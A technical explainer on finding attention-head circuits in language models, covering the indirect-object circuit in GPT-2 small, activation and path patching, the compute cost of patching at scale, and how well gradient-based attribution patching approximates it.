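# Finding circuit heads without intervention: what cheap attention statistics can and cannot show

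## Attention heads, circuits and the tests that decide membership

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by working out what its internal parts do. Much of this work on language models concerns attention heads, small units that move information from one word of a text to another. A model can have hundreds or thousands of heads, but often a small set of them is mostly responsible for a particular behaviour. Researchers call such a set of components a circuit.

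Researchers usually test whether a head belongs to a circuit by intervening on it, which means changing the head's output and measuring the effect on the model's answer. Doing this for each head takes computing time. An ordinary run of the model already produces numbers for every head, such as how sharply it concentrates its attention and on which word. The question is whether researchers can use those numbers to identify the same heads that they find by intervening.

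### Inside one attention head

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer adds to it. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, followed by an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit. A higher logit means the model considers that token more likely to come next. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in total. L9H9 means layer 9, head 9, counting from zero.

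Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$. At position $i$, a head does the following:

1. It multiplies $x_i$ by a learned matrix $W_Q$ to get a query $q_i$, and multiplies the vector at each position up to and including $i$ by $W_K$ to get keys $k_j$.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of these vectors (often 64 or 128). The results are the attention scores.
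3. It applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum. This gives the attention pattern, a set of positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
4. It multiplies each $x_j$ by $W_V$ to get a value vector, and averages the values using the weights.
5. It multiplies that average by an output matrix $W_O$, and the model adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

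In one line:

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The formula has two parts. The QK part, $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, determines where the head attends, and the OV part, $W_O W_V$, determines what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. A statistic computed from the attention pattern alone therefore contains no information about the OV part. Two heads can have the same pattern but push the model's answer in opposite directions, and some heads in GPT-2 small come very close to doing this.

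### The indirect-object circuit

They appear in a circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in GPT-2 small and described in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences like "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 examples from 15 templates, and the model preferred the correct name to the repeated one in 99.3% of them. The paper's main measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Alice" minus the logit of "Bob", which averaged 3.56.

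One can solve the task by listing the names, removing the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. The heads in the circuit carry out approximately this procedure.

| Class | Heads | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | At "went", record that "Bob" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | At the second "Bob", attend to the first |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | At the second "Bob", attend to "went", the token after the first |
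| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | At the final "to", attend to the second "Bob" and steer the name movers off "Bob" |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | At the final "to", attend to "Alice" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Take over when the name movers are out of action |

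An induction head attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current one. It can do this only because a previous-token head has already written to that position which token came before it. At the second "Bob", the induction head therefore attends to "went", the token after the first "Bob". Duplicate-token heads also detect that the name has already occurred, but they do so by attending directly to the first "Bob".

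The S-inhibition heads then carry the result to the end of the sentence, where it enters the queries of the name movers. They carry mostly positional information. Wang and colleagues patched in S-inhibition outputs from altered sentences, in which the position of the first "Bob", the identity of the repeated name, or both were wrong. The resulting logit difference was close to $2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$, where each variable is 1 for the original information and −1 for inverted information (a random name counts as $S_{tok} = 0$). Position therefore affected the logit difference more than twice as much as the name did.

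With "Bob" suppressed, the name movers put an average weight of 0.59 on the correct name. They also copy what they attend to. When Wang and colleagues ran name tokens through each name mover's OV part, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The negative name movers also attend to names but make the model less likely to predict them. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges the prediction.

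Some circuit members have less tidy attention patterns. L5H8 counts as an induction head, yet its attention weight on the token after the first "Bob" is below 0.1.

Wang and colleagues count 26 heads in the IOI circuit, in seven classes, and the head-by-head list in their appendix adds up to 26. However, the abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the ICLR website gives 28. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) lists the same circuit as 18 heads in six groups, which is what remains after subtracting the eight backup heads. Anyone who scores a method against "the IOI circuit" therefore has to specify which list they used.

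### Patching one head

Activation patching is the standard way to test a single component. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as running the model on one prompt while overwriting some activations with values saved from another. Take this pair:

- Clean: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to" (answer: Alice)
- Corrupted: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a drink to" (answer: Bob)

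The experimenter runs the clean prompt and saves the output of L9H9 at the last position. Next comes the corrupted prompt, run normally. The third run uses the corrupted prompt again, but with L9H9's output at the last position replaced by the saved clean value, and everything after it recomputes. In all three runs the experimenter records the same logit difference, Alice minus Bob, and normalises:

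$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and −1.4 in the patched run. The effect is 2.1 / 7 = 0.3, so patching this one head restores 30% of the gap. A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. Because the clean and corrupted values are symmetric around zero, a patch that only destroyed the model's preference between the two names would bring the logit difference to zero and score 0.5, even though the head contributed nothing towards "Alice".

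Measuring the logit difference, rather than just the probability of "Alice", cancels out components that raise the logits of both names, for instance because a name of some kind has to come next. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends the difference for this reason. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also prefers it, partly because it can detect components that work against the right answer.

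The choice of corrupted prompt matters as much as the choice of metric. Both prompts above contain a repeated name, so a head that detects only whether some name is repeated would give the same output on each, and patching it would have no effect. Finding that head requires a corrupted prompt with no repeated name, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to".

The direction of patching also affects which components pass the test. Patching clean values into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted values into the clean run (noising) tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy example that the two can give different circuits. If component C works only when A and B are both intact, denoising A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, whereas noising A breaks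 the behaviour. If either A or B is enough, denoising A restores the behaviour, and noising A has no effect because B is still intact. The IOI circuit is partly of this second kind because it has backup name movers.

### Ablation and path patching

Ablation removes a head's contribution without needing a matched second prompt. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found this noisy, possibly because later components rely on the head's average output as a kind of constant. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, so an average over IOI prompts would keep the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, using the same template to preserve the grammar. A third variant, resample ablation,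 inserts the head's output from another input and is the same operation as noising.

Patching and ablation both measure a head's total effect, including whatever passes through later heads. An S-inhibition head and a name mover can both show a large effect, although only the name mover writes the answer. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate the two cases. It needs a sender (one head), a receiver (for instance the final residual stream, or the queries of the name movers) and two prompts: the IOI sentence, and a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Carol and Dan went to the store, Eve gave a drink to". It takes four passes:

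1. Run the three-name prompt and save all activations.
2. Run the IOI prompt and save all activations.
3. Run the IOI prompt again with the sender set to its three-name output and every other head frozen at its IOI output. MLPs recompute. Save what would arrive at the receiver.
4. Run the IOI prompt once more, insert the saved value at the receiver only, let everything later recompute, and read off the logit difference.

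Freezing the other heads in step 3 blocks every route that runs through them, so any change at the receiver comes directly from the sender.

With the final residual stream as receiver, setting L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 to its three-name output sharply lowered the logit difference; these are the name movers. Doing the same to L10H7 or L11H10, the negative name movers, raised it. Wang and colleagues then made the name movers' queries the receiver, found the four S-inhibition heads, and continued backwards towards the input. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the analysis on the larger GPT-2 medium and found the same kinds of component. One difference is that the negative head in GPT-2 medium attends only to the second "Bob" and lowers its logit, which helps the model. It was also the most important single head in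 their path patching.

### What a verdict of membership depends on

Each of these procedures gives every head a score, and a researcher chooses the threshold for membership. "L9H9 is in the circuit" means that the head's effect exceeds that threshold on a particular task, by a particular metric, under a particular intervention. Changing the task, metric, intervention or threshold can change whether heads near the threshold count as part of the circuit.

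The thresholds are fairly loose. Wang and colleagues write that, after knocking out the three name movers, they "arbitrarily" kept as backup name movers the eight heads outside the other groups whose effect exceeded 2%. They add that the exact choice makes little difference to how the circuit behaves, which supports the circuit as a whole more than the membership of any particular backup head. Merullo and colleagues, comparing circuits across tasks, took the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching, a rule that always returns some heads, however weak their effects.

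Testing the whole circuit does not settle which heads belong in it either. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside their 26 heads except the MLPs, the logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. But a naive version without the backup heads, the negative heads and three of the weaker early heads, which leaves 13 heads, came within 0.1. By that criterion, half the heads look dispensable. The argument for including them is that the larger circuit behaves more like the full model when parts of the circuit are also knocked out. For example, knocking out the three name movers lowers the full model's logit difference by only 5%, because the backups compensate. Even the larger circuit fails the hardest version of this test, in which a greedy search found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the full model up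 to 3.09 apart. The reference list used to score methods that don't use intervention is therefore a good approximation with known gaps.

Heimersheim and Nanda add that patching results hold only for the prompts that produced them. Wang and colleagues saw this in their own circuit when they inserted a sentence that repeated the correct name as well. The S-inhibition heads attended to that repetition too, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. Labels for what a head does are even less reliable on other text. Earlier work had labelled L2H6 a previous-token head in the IOI circuit of another model, Pythia-160M. Haklay and colleagues checked this head on 150 pieces of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

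A single head may also be the wrong unit to test for circuit membership. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, presented at ICML 2026, studies transformers trained on artificial sequences with several independent hidden factors. The computation for each factor constrained only the heads' combined contribution, so the model did not have to give each factor its own heads. If natural language works the same way, the question of whether a head belongs to a circuit will sometimes have no clear answer.

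### Observing, estimating, intervening

A researcher can study L9H9 in three ways. A per-head diagnostic, such as the attention weight L9H9 puts on "Alice", comes from an ordinary forward pass of the unmodified model. Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching by multiplying the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the head's output by the difference between the head's clean and corrupted outputs. Activation patching and ablation change the head's output and measure the result, which requires a separate run for each head. Circuit membership is a claim about what the model would have done if the head had behaved differently, but a diagnostic only describes what the head did. The two may disagree, so measuring how often they agree requires a comparison across many heads.

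To evaluate an attention statistic, we rank the heads by it and compare the ranking with the list of circuit heads from the causal test. If we select the heads above some cut-off, precision is the share of selected heads that belong to the circuit, and recall is the share of circuit heads that were selected. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen circuit head ranks above a randomly chosen head outside the circuit, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

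Suppose a model has eight heads, and the three circuit heads rank first, third and sixth. Selecting the top three finds two of them, so precision and recall are both 2/3. Of the 15 pairs of a circuit head and a non-circuit head, 11 have the circuit head ranked higher, giving an AUC of 0.73.

AUC can make a method look more useful than it is when circuit heads are scarce. In GPT-2 small, 26 of the 144 heads are circuit heads, so a random selection has a precision of about 18%. A score that ranked 20 irrelevant heads first, then all 26 circuit heads, then the rest would have an AUC of 0.83, but anyone who tested only its first 20 candidates would find no circuit heads.

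## The cost of intervening on every head

A ranking that misplaces some circuit heads can still be useful if the causal test takes much more compute. Activation patching needs one run per head, while a single forward pass gives a diagnostic for every head.

The gap widens as models grow, because a larger model has more heads and each run takes more computation. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and about 124 million parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads has 5,120 heads. A forward pass or a diagnostic on this model takes about 560 times as much computation as on GPT-2 small, and patching every head once takes about 20,000 times as much.

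The most direct statement of this argument for attention statistics is in a personal blog post, *Attention Diagnostics* (Fields, 2026). Fields computes two numbers that describe how sharply a head attends, and points out that they need "no gradients, no activation patching". The post also suggests using correlations between heads to find a few candidates to test by intervening. In drafting notes left as a hidden comment in the site's feed, Fields makes the stronger claim that the diagnostics could work on models where intervening on each component is "prohibitively expensive". The published post doesn't make this claim, and its one experiment is on GPT-2 small, where patching all 144 heads takes seconds on a modern GPU.

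Similarly, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) write in *APP*, a preprint about path patching, that repeating the procedure for every component "quickly becomes prohibitively costly" as models get larger. Whether that is true depends a lot on what the researcher is searching for.

### Counting the runs

For one batch of prompt pairs, patching every head in GPT-2 small takes a clean run, a corrupted run and 144 patched runs. This count grows in proportion to the number of heads. The number of connections between heads grows much faster. A head can only affect heads in later layers, so a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads has

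$$\binom{L}{2} H^2 = \frac{L(L-1)}{2}\, H^2$$

pairs to test. That is 66 × 144 = 9,504 pairs for GPT-2 small, and 3,160 × 4,096, or about 12.9 million, for the model with 5,120 heads.

More detailed questions multiply these numbers. A head may matter at one token position and do nothing at the others, so a researcher may want to patch each position separately. An earlier head can also affect a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values, and a researcher may want to test each of these separately. To find out when a circuit forms, a researcher has to repeat the search on many checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training.

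The table below shows the number of patched runs, with prompts of 15 tokens for GPT-2 small and 100 tokens for the larger model. The last column is a rough estimate for a batch of 128 prompts. It assumes two arithmetic operations per parameter per token and a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, so it could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

| Search | Runs, GPT-2 small | Runs, 80 layers × 64 heads | GPU-hours, larger model |
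|---|---|---|---|
| Single heads | 144 | 5,120 | 6.4 |
| Single heads at each position | 2,160 | 512,000 | 640 |
| Single heads, 10 tasks, 100 checkpoints | 144,000 | 5.12 million | 6,400 |
| Pairs of heads | 9,504 | 12.9 million | 16,000 |
| Pairs, with Q, K and V separate | 28,512 | 38.8 million | 48,000 |
| Pairs, with Q, K and V separate, at each position | 427,680 | 3.9 billion | 4.8 million |

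A careful implementation can cut the work of a whole sweep by about half. Patching a head doesn't change the layers before it, so each run can start from saved activations at that head's layer. By comparison, a single forward pass over the same batch takes less than five seconds of GPU time.

### Patching a 70-billion-parameter model

By this estimate, a machine with eight GPUs could patch every head of the larger model in under an hour. That is practical, and researchers were already patching a model of this size in 2023. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads, answers multiple-choice questions. They had good reason to choose a large model, because on a standard benchmark with answers labeled A to D, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 68%,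 while the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing.

However, they didn't patch all 5,120 heads to measure their total effects. They first used a cheap calculation to choose which ones to patch. Because the final residual stream is a sum, the logits can be split into one contribution per component, and a single forward pass gives all of them. If $f(p)$ is what a component writes at the last position on prompt $p$, its direct contribution to the logits is

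$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}_p}\, W_U\, f(p)$$

$W_U$ is the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, and $\mathrm{RMS}_p$ is the root mean square of the final residual stream, which the model divides by before applying $W_U$. Lieberum and colleagues subtracted each component's mean contribution to the four letters from its contribution to the correct letter, then averaged the difference over 128 prompts. 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) made up 80% of the total positive contribution. They patched these 45 individually and then all together, and the joint patch recovered most of the model's accuracy on the selected questions.

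The patching results matched the direct contributions only loosely. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when patched. L24H18's effect was far larger than its direct contribution, because it mostly works through later heads, which use its output to select the right letter. It was still on the list of 45, but a head that works in the same way and writes a little less to the logits directly would have been left out. The Chinchilla study shows that patching works on a model of this size, but it relied on a forward-pass screen that can miss heads of this kind.

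Lieberum and colleagues also ran a large search over connections. For each head that attends to the correct letter, they patched the output of every eligible component at the final token into the head's query and recorded how its attention changed. One of these heads, L40H62, has about 2,500 heads in earlier layers. A head's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so one can subtract the old output, add the patched one and recompute only the receiving head's attention. This can avoid thousands of runs of a very large model. The other layers have to run again only if the researcher wants to know the effect on the final answer.

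### What more recent studies patch

Sweeps over all heads are routine on mid-sized models. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, looked for heads that carry out the steps of simple logic puzzles, such as choosing the next premise or rule. They scored every head in four models, the largest being Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters. They used four kinds of corrupted prompt and patched two sets of positions for each, so each model required eight full sweeps. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so its eight sweeps took 8,192 patched runs per batch.

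Nguyen and colleagues were much more selective about pairs of heads. Llama-3.1-8B has about 508,000 pairs in different layers, but they drew their circuit diagrams from the five top-scoring heads for each of eight roles, which gives at most 40 heads and 780 pairs.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, ranked the heads of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, so that they could keep full attention in only the most important heads and use a variant that needs less compute in the rest. They patched each head on five retrieval tasks, with eight prompt pairs per task and a context length of about 4,000 tokens. They then used path patching to trace which earlier heads fed the important ones, and this converged after about two rounds. The paper calls the procedure "lightweight" and says it needs only a few forward passes. That number of passes seems inconsistent with a separate run per head,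 since 448 heads and 40 prompt pairs make 17,920 patched prompts. But the model is small, and those runs take only about ten minutes of GPU time on the same assumptions as in the table. Tan and colleagues also report that the ranking is already stable with around six samples.

The two studies suggest that for models of up to 14 billion parameters, the compute needed for a single-head sweep is a weak reason to use an attention statistic instead. Neither study establishes an upper limit on what researchers can patch.

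### Where cost does rule out a full search

Testing every pair takes the 16,000 GPU-hours listed in the table, which is beyond most academic budgets. Separating inputs and positions raises this to about 550 years on one GPU. Compute also grows with prompt length, and with 8,192 tokens instead of 100, even the single-head sweep takes over 500 GPU-hours.

Researchers rarely test every pair, though. Path patching usually starts at the output and works backwards, so it only tests connections into heads it has already accepted. If each of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit served as a receiver in turn, the search would cover 2,268 pairs, less than a quarter of the 9,504 in GPT-2 small. The saving is smaller for larger circuits. Andersen and colleagues ran an automated version of this search on four models, up to Qwen2.5-7B, and one of their IOI circuits for that model had 221 of its 784 heads.

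Andersen and colleagues completed the search on all four models, for five tasks with 100 prompts each, despite describing the computation as prohibitive. Their method uses two thresholds to decide which heads to accept, with four candidate values for each. Changing a threshold can admit different receivers, which need new patching runs. They say that this restricted their search for good settings on the larger models, and that neither path patching nor their faster version (which prunes unpromising heads first) consistently found the best circuits. So in their case, the computation required reduced the quality of the circuits.

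A per-head diagnostic gives one number per head and doesn't show which head feeds which, so it can at most shorten the list of heads to pair up. Correlations between the diagnostics of different heads give a number for each pair, but Fields cautions that two heads may correlate only because both follow a third.

Diagnostics are most clearly justified in a survey of single heads over many tasks and checkpoints. For ten tasks and 100 checkpoints on the larger model, patching would take about 6,400 GPU-hours, while forward passes alone would take a little over one. Someone doing such a survey might reasonably accept a fair number of errors from the diagnostics if they had checked the error rate by patching on a few checkpoints.

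### Reading the attention pattern

Collecting forward-pass statistics also adds computing time, because efficient implementations don't keep the attention pattern. Fields notes that the pattern is "already computed in the forward pass", but fused attention kernels such as FlashAttention, which most large models now use, compute it in small blocks, add each block's contribution to the head's output and discard the block. The full pattern is never in memory, so a researcher who wants to read it has to switch to a slower implementation or recompute the part they want.

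For short prompts this hardly matters. At 100 tokens, the patterns of all 5,120 heads take up about 102 MB at two bytes per entry. But every token has a weight for every other token, so the size grows with the square of the prompt length. At 8,192 tokens it comes to

$$8{,}192^2 \times 5{,}120 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 687 \text{ GB}$$

for a single prompt, more than eight GPUs with 80 GB of memory each can hold. Almost half of the entries are zero, because a token can't attend to later ones, so compact storage would halve this. It also helps to process one layer at a time, computing the statistic and then throwing the patterns away. That needs about 8.6 GB at any moment.

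Many statistics use only one row of a head's attention pattern, the weights from the final position to all tokens. These rows take up 84 MB in total across all heads, and recomputing them from the saved queries and keys adds roughly 0.001% to the compute of the forward pass. Reading the pattern therefore takes almost no extra compute if the final position is the right place to look.

Heads in a circuit often act at positions other than the last one. In the IOI circuit, the previous-token heads act at "went" and the induction heads act at the second "Bob", so a statistic that reads only the final row measures these heads at the wrong position. Storing a few extra rows takes little memory, but the researcher has to know which ones to store, and in an unmapped circuit this is partly guesswork.

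### Prompts and researcher time

Intervening on heads often takes more human effort than computing time. Patching needs matched prompt pairs, which must be written carefully. For one of their four kinds of corruption, Nguyen and colleagues had to rewrite two rules in each puzzle so that a different continuation became correct. Lieberum and colleagues had to adjust the wording of their prompts so that Chinchilla would put its probability on a single token for each letter, rather than spreading it over several nearly identical ones. They describe identifying circuits by hand as very labour-intensive.

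An attention statistic avoids some of this work. It doesn't use the logits, so the researcher doesn't need to choose a correct and a wrong answer token. But a sharp attention pattern on one set of prompts is little evidence about a particular task, so the researcher still needs a second set for comparison. Fields uses 50 IOI prompts and 50 similar prompts without a repeated name, all 15 tokens long. The equal length matters because the range of the sharpness measure depends on the number of tokens. According to the drafting notes, there were three versions of these prompts, so preparing them evidently took some work too.

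The statistic also needs labels from causal tests, both to choose a cut-off and to estimate how many of the selected heads are false alarms. On GPT-2 small the labels come from Wang and colleagues' circuit, but for a new behaviour somebody has to produce them by intervening on at least some heads. The drafting notes list this as an open problem, since it is unclear how the diagnostics could be useful when the circuit isn't known in advance.

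A researcher who has matched prompts and an answer to score can use attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate, instead of a full patching sweep. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many heads the model has. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the total is about four forward passes. Compared with attribution patching, an attention statistic reduces compute by a factor of four at most, and by only two if it also needs a pass over a second set of prompts.

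## Gradient approximations to patching

Attribution patching weakens the argument for using attention statistics to save compute. It needs only slightly more compute than they do, and it estimates the causal effect of every head, while attention statistics don't estimate causal effects at all. An attention statistic therefore has to do more than save compute relative to exhaustive patching. It also has to be useful to someone who could compute a gradient instead.

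Nanda calculates in *Attribution Patching* that estimating the effect of each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at every position of a 100-token prompt is about 30,000 times faster than patching them one at a time. Nanda presents the method as a way to find candidates for activation patching, not as a replacement for it. The quality of those candidates depends on how well a gradient predicts the result of a patch.

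### Deriving the estimate

Suppose we patch clean activations into the corrupted run. Let $m(a)$ be the logit difference when we set one head's output to $a$ and let everything after it recompute. Patching measures $m(a_{\text{clean}}) - m(a_{\text{corr}})$. A first-order Taylor expansion around the corrupted value gives

$$m(a_{\text{clean}}) \approx m(a_{\text{corr}}) + (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a = a_{\text{corr}}}$$

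so the estimated effect is the last term, the change in the head's output dotted with the gradient. A clean forward pass supplies $a_{\text{clean}}$ for every head, and a corrupted one supplies $a_{\text{corr}}$. One backward pass from the logit difference then gives the gradients for all heads together, because they all describe the same unmodified corrupted run. To estimate noising instead, swap the two prompts and take the gradient on the clean run.

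The estimate is exact if the rest of the model responds linearly to changes in the head's output. Nanda expects the approximation to work better for small changes than for large ones. The IOI tests on GPT-2 small are consistent with this, since the approximation was good for head outputs but bad for the whole residual stream and the first MLP.

### A toy model with two heads

Consider a toy model in which heads A and B each write a single number. Head A's number, $a$, goes straight into the logit difference. Head B's number, $b$, goes into the query of a later name mover, like the output of an S-inhibition head. The name mover puts a weight of $\sigma(b) = 1/(1+e^{-b})$ on "Alice" and the rest on "Bob", which is what a softmax over two positions does. It then raises each name's logit by twice the weight on that name. The logit difference is

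$$m = a + 2\sigma(b) - 2\,(1 - \sigma(b)) = a + 4\sigma(b) - 2$$

Let $a$ go from −0.5 in the corrupted run to 0.5 in the clean run, and $b$ from −5 to 5.

| Head | Change in output | Gradient in corrupted run | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 10 | 0.027 | 0.27 | 3.95 |

The estimate is exact for head A but about 15 times too small for head B. In the corrupted run, the name mover already puts 99.3% of its weight on "Bob". The softmax is saturated, so a slightly different query changes almost nothing and the gradient is close to zero. Patching head B moves nearly all of the weight to "Alice", but the gradient doesn't reflect this. Ranking the heads by the estimate would put A first, although B has four times the effect. Starting from the clean run wouldn't help, because the softmax is just as flat there.

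Heads that work by changing a later head's attention are therefore at particular risk of being underestimated. The preprint *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that attribution patching underestimates the effect of L4H11, a previous-token head in the IOI circuit, by a factor of 4.4. Saturation is a plausible explanation, because L4H11's output reaches the answer through the attention of the induction heads.

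### AtP\* and its two repairs

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identify saturation and cancellation as the two main reasons why attribution patching misses important components. Their improved method, AtP\*, includes a fix for each.

For saturation, they recompute the softmax exactly when estimating the effect of a head's query or key, and use the gradient only for what comes after. If $A$ is the head's attention pattern and $A_{\text{patched}}$ is the pattern with the patched query, the estimate is

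$$(A_{\text{patched}} - A)^{\top} \frac{\partial m}{\partial A}$$

Doing this for all queries and keys adds less compute than two forward passes. In the toy model, it correctly estimates the effect of the name mover's query as 3.95. However, it only fixes the estimates for queries and keys. Head B's output would still score 0.27, because its gradient passes through the flat softmax. A researcher would learn that the name mover's query matters, but would have to find out separately which earlier head controls it.

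Cancellation occurs when a component's effects on the answer through different routes nearly offset each other. Suppose a head directly raises the logit difference by 1.00 but lowers it by 0.90 through later heads, so its true effect is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, so a small error on one route makes the estimated total 90% too low.

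GradDrop fixes this by computing the estimate once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. Blocking a layer on one of the routes stops the routes from cancelling. GradDrop then averages the absolute values of these estimates. For a model with $L$ layers, this takes $L$ extra backward passes, or about half as many if the software reuses intermediate results. At 80 layers, that is still far less compute than patching 5,120 heads.

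Kramár and colleagues checked this explanation on individual MLP neurons in Pythia-12B. For two of the three large misses they highlight, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which suggests strong cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so its direct and indirect effects can't have cancelled, although effects along different indirect routes might have cancelled each other.

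They also compared attribution patching with other shortcuts on Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes each method needed to find the $K$ components with the largest true effects, including the passes spent patching candidates to confirm them. The alternatives were patching components in an uninformed order, patching random subsets, and patching fixed blocks before looking inside the promising ones. Attribution patching beat all of these, and AtP\* improved on it. It was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text passages, where the difference between the prompts doesn't isolate any particular circuit.

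GradDrop helped less over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend only the softmax repair for attention components in that setting. Because the confirming patches remove false positives, their comparison doesn't show how common false positives are or how accurate the estimated effect sizes are. They also didn't check the results against circuits found by hand.

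### Agreement with patching on attention

Like softmax, the MLPs and layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before it enters each component, are nonlinear and so introduce error. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by replacing the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for tracing an output back to the components that produced it. For GPT-2, this amounts to an ordinary backward pass in which the standard deviation that layer normalisation divides by and a gating factor in the MLP's activation function are treated as constants. The number of passes stays the same.

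They compared both methods with activation patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs. The correlations for attention outputs were:

| Model | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.961 | 0.982 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.981 | 0.986 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.879 | 0.903 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.933 | 0.965 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.569 |

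Attribution patching works very well on GPT-2 small, the model used in most of these comparisons, but that doesn't guarantee it works on other models. Size alone doesn't explain the failures, since the estimates are good for Gemma2-2B and poor for the smaller GPT-2 large. Saturated attention doesn't explain the poor estimates for GPT-2 large either, because RelP improved them while using the ordinary gradient through the softmax. That improvement must come from RelP's changes to layer normalisation and the MLPs.

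Relevance propagation also has an optional rule that treats attention weights as constants. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left it out. With that rule, a head that acts only by changing a later head's attention would score zero, so RelP would be unsuitable for finding the S-inhibition heads.

These correlations appear to describe whole attention layers, not single heads, and a few large effects can produce a high correlation even if the rest of the ranking is poor. *When Attribution Patching Lies* compares heads more directly on the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The top five heads by attribution patching and the top five by activation patching overlapped by 70.1% in one setting and 76.0% in the other. For the top 20, the overlap was only 49.1% and 49.8%. So attribution patching finds most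 of the top five heads, but about half of its top 20 differ from those that activation patching would give.

The same preprint adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion. In the toy model, this would raise head B's estimate from 0.27 to 1.58, which is above head A's but still well below 3.95. A version that makes the correction in several steps raised the top-five overlap to 83.2% in the first setting and 79.6% in the second, but it raised the top-20 overlap to only 53.8% and 51.3%.

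Some disagreements between gradient estimates and patching may be useful to a researcher looking for redundant parts of a circuit. Nanda found that backup heads in the IOI circuit can have large gradient estimates even though patching shows little effect, because their responses to the full change cancel out.

### Estimating connections between heads

The saving is larger still for connections between components. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of replacing only what component $v$ receives from component $u$. For noising, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, give the formula as

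$$g(u \to v) = (z_u^{\text{corr}} - z_u^{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \nabla_v\, m$$

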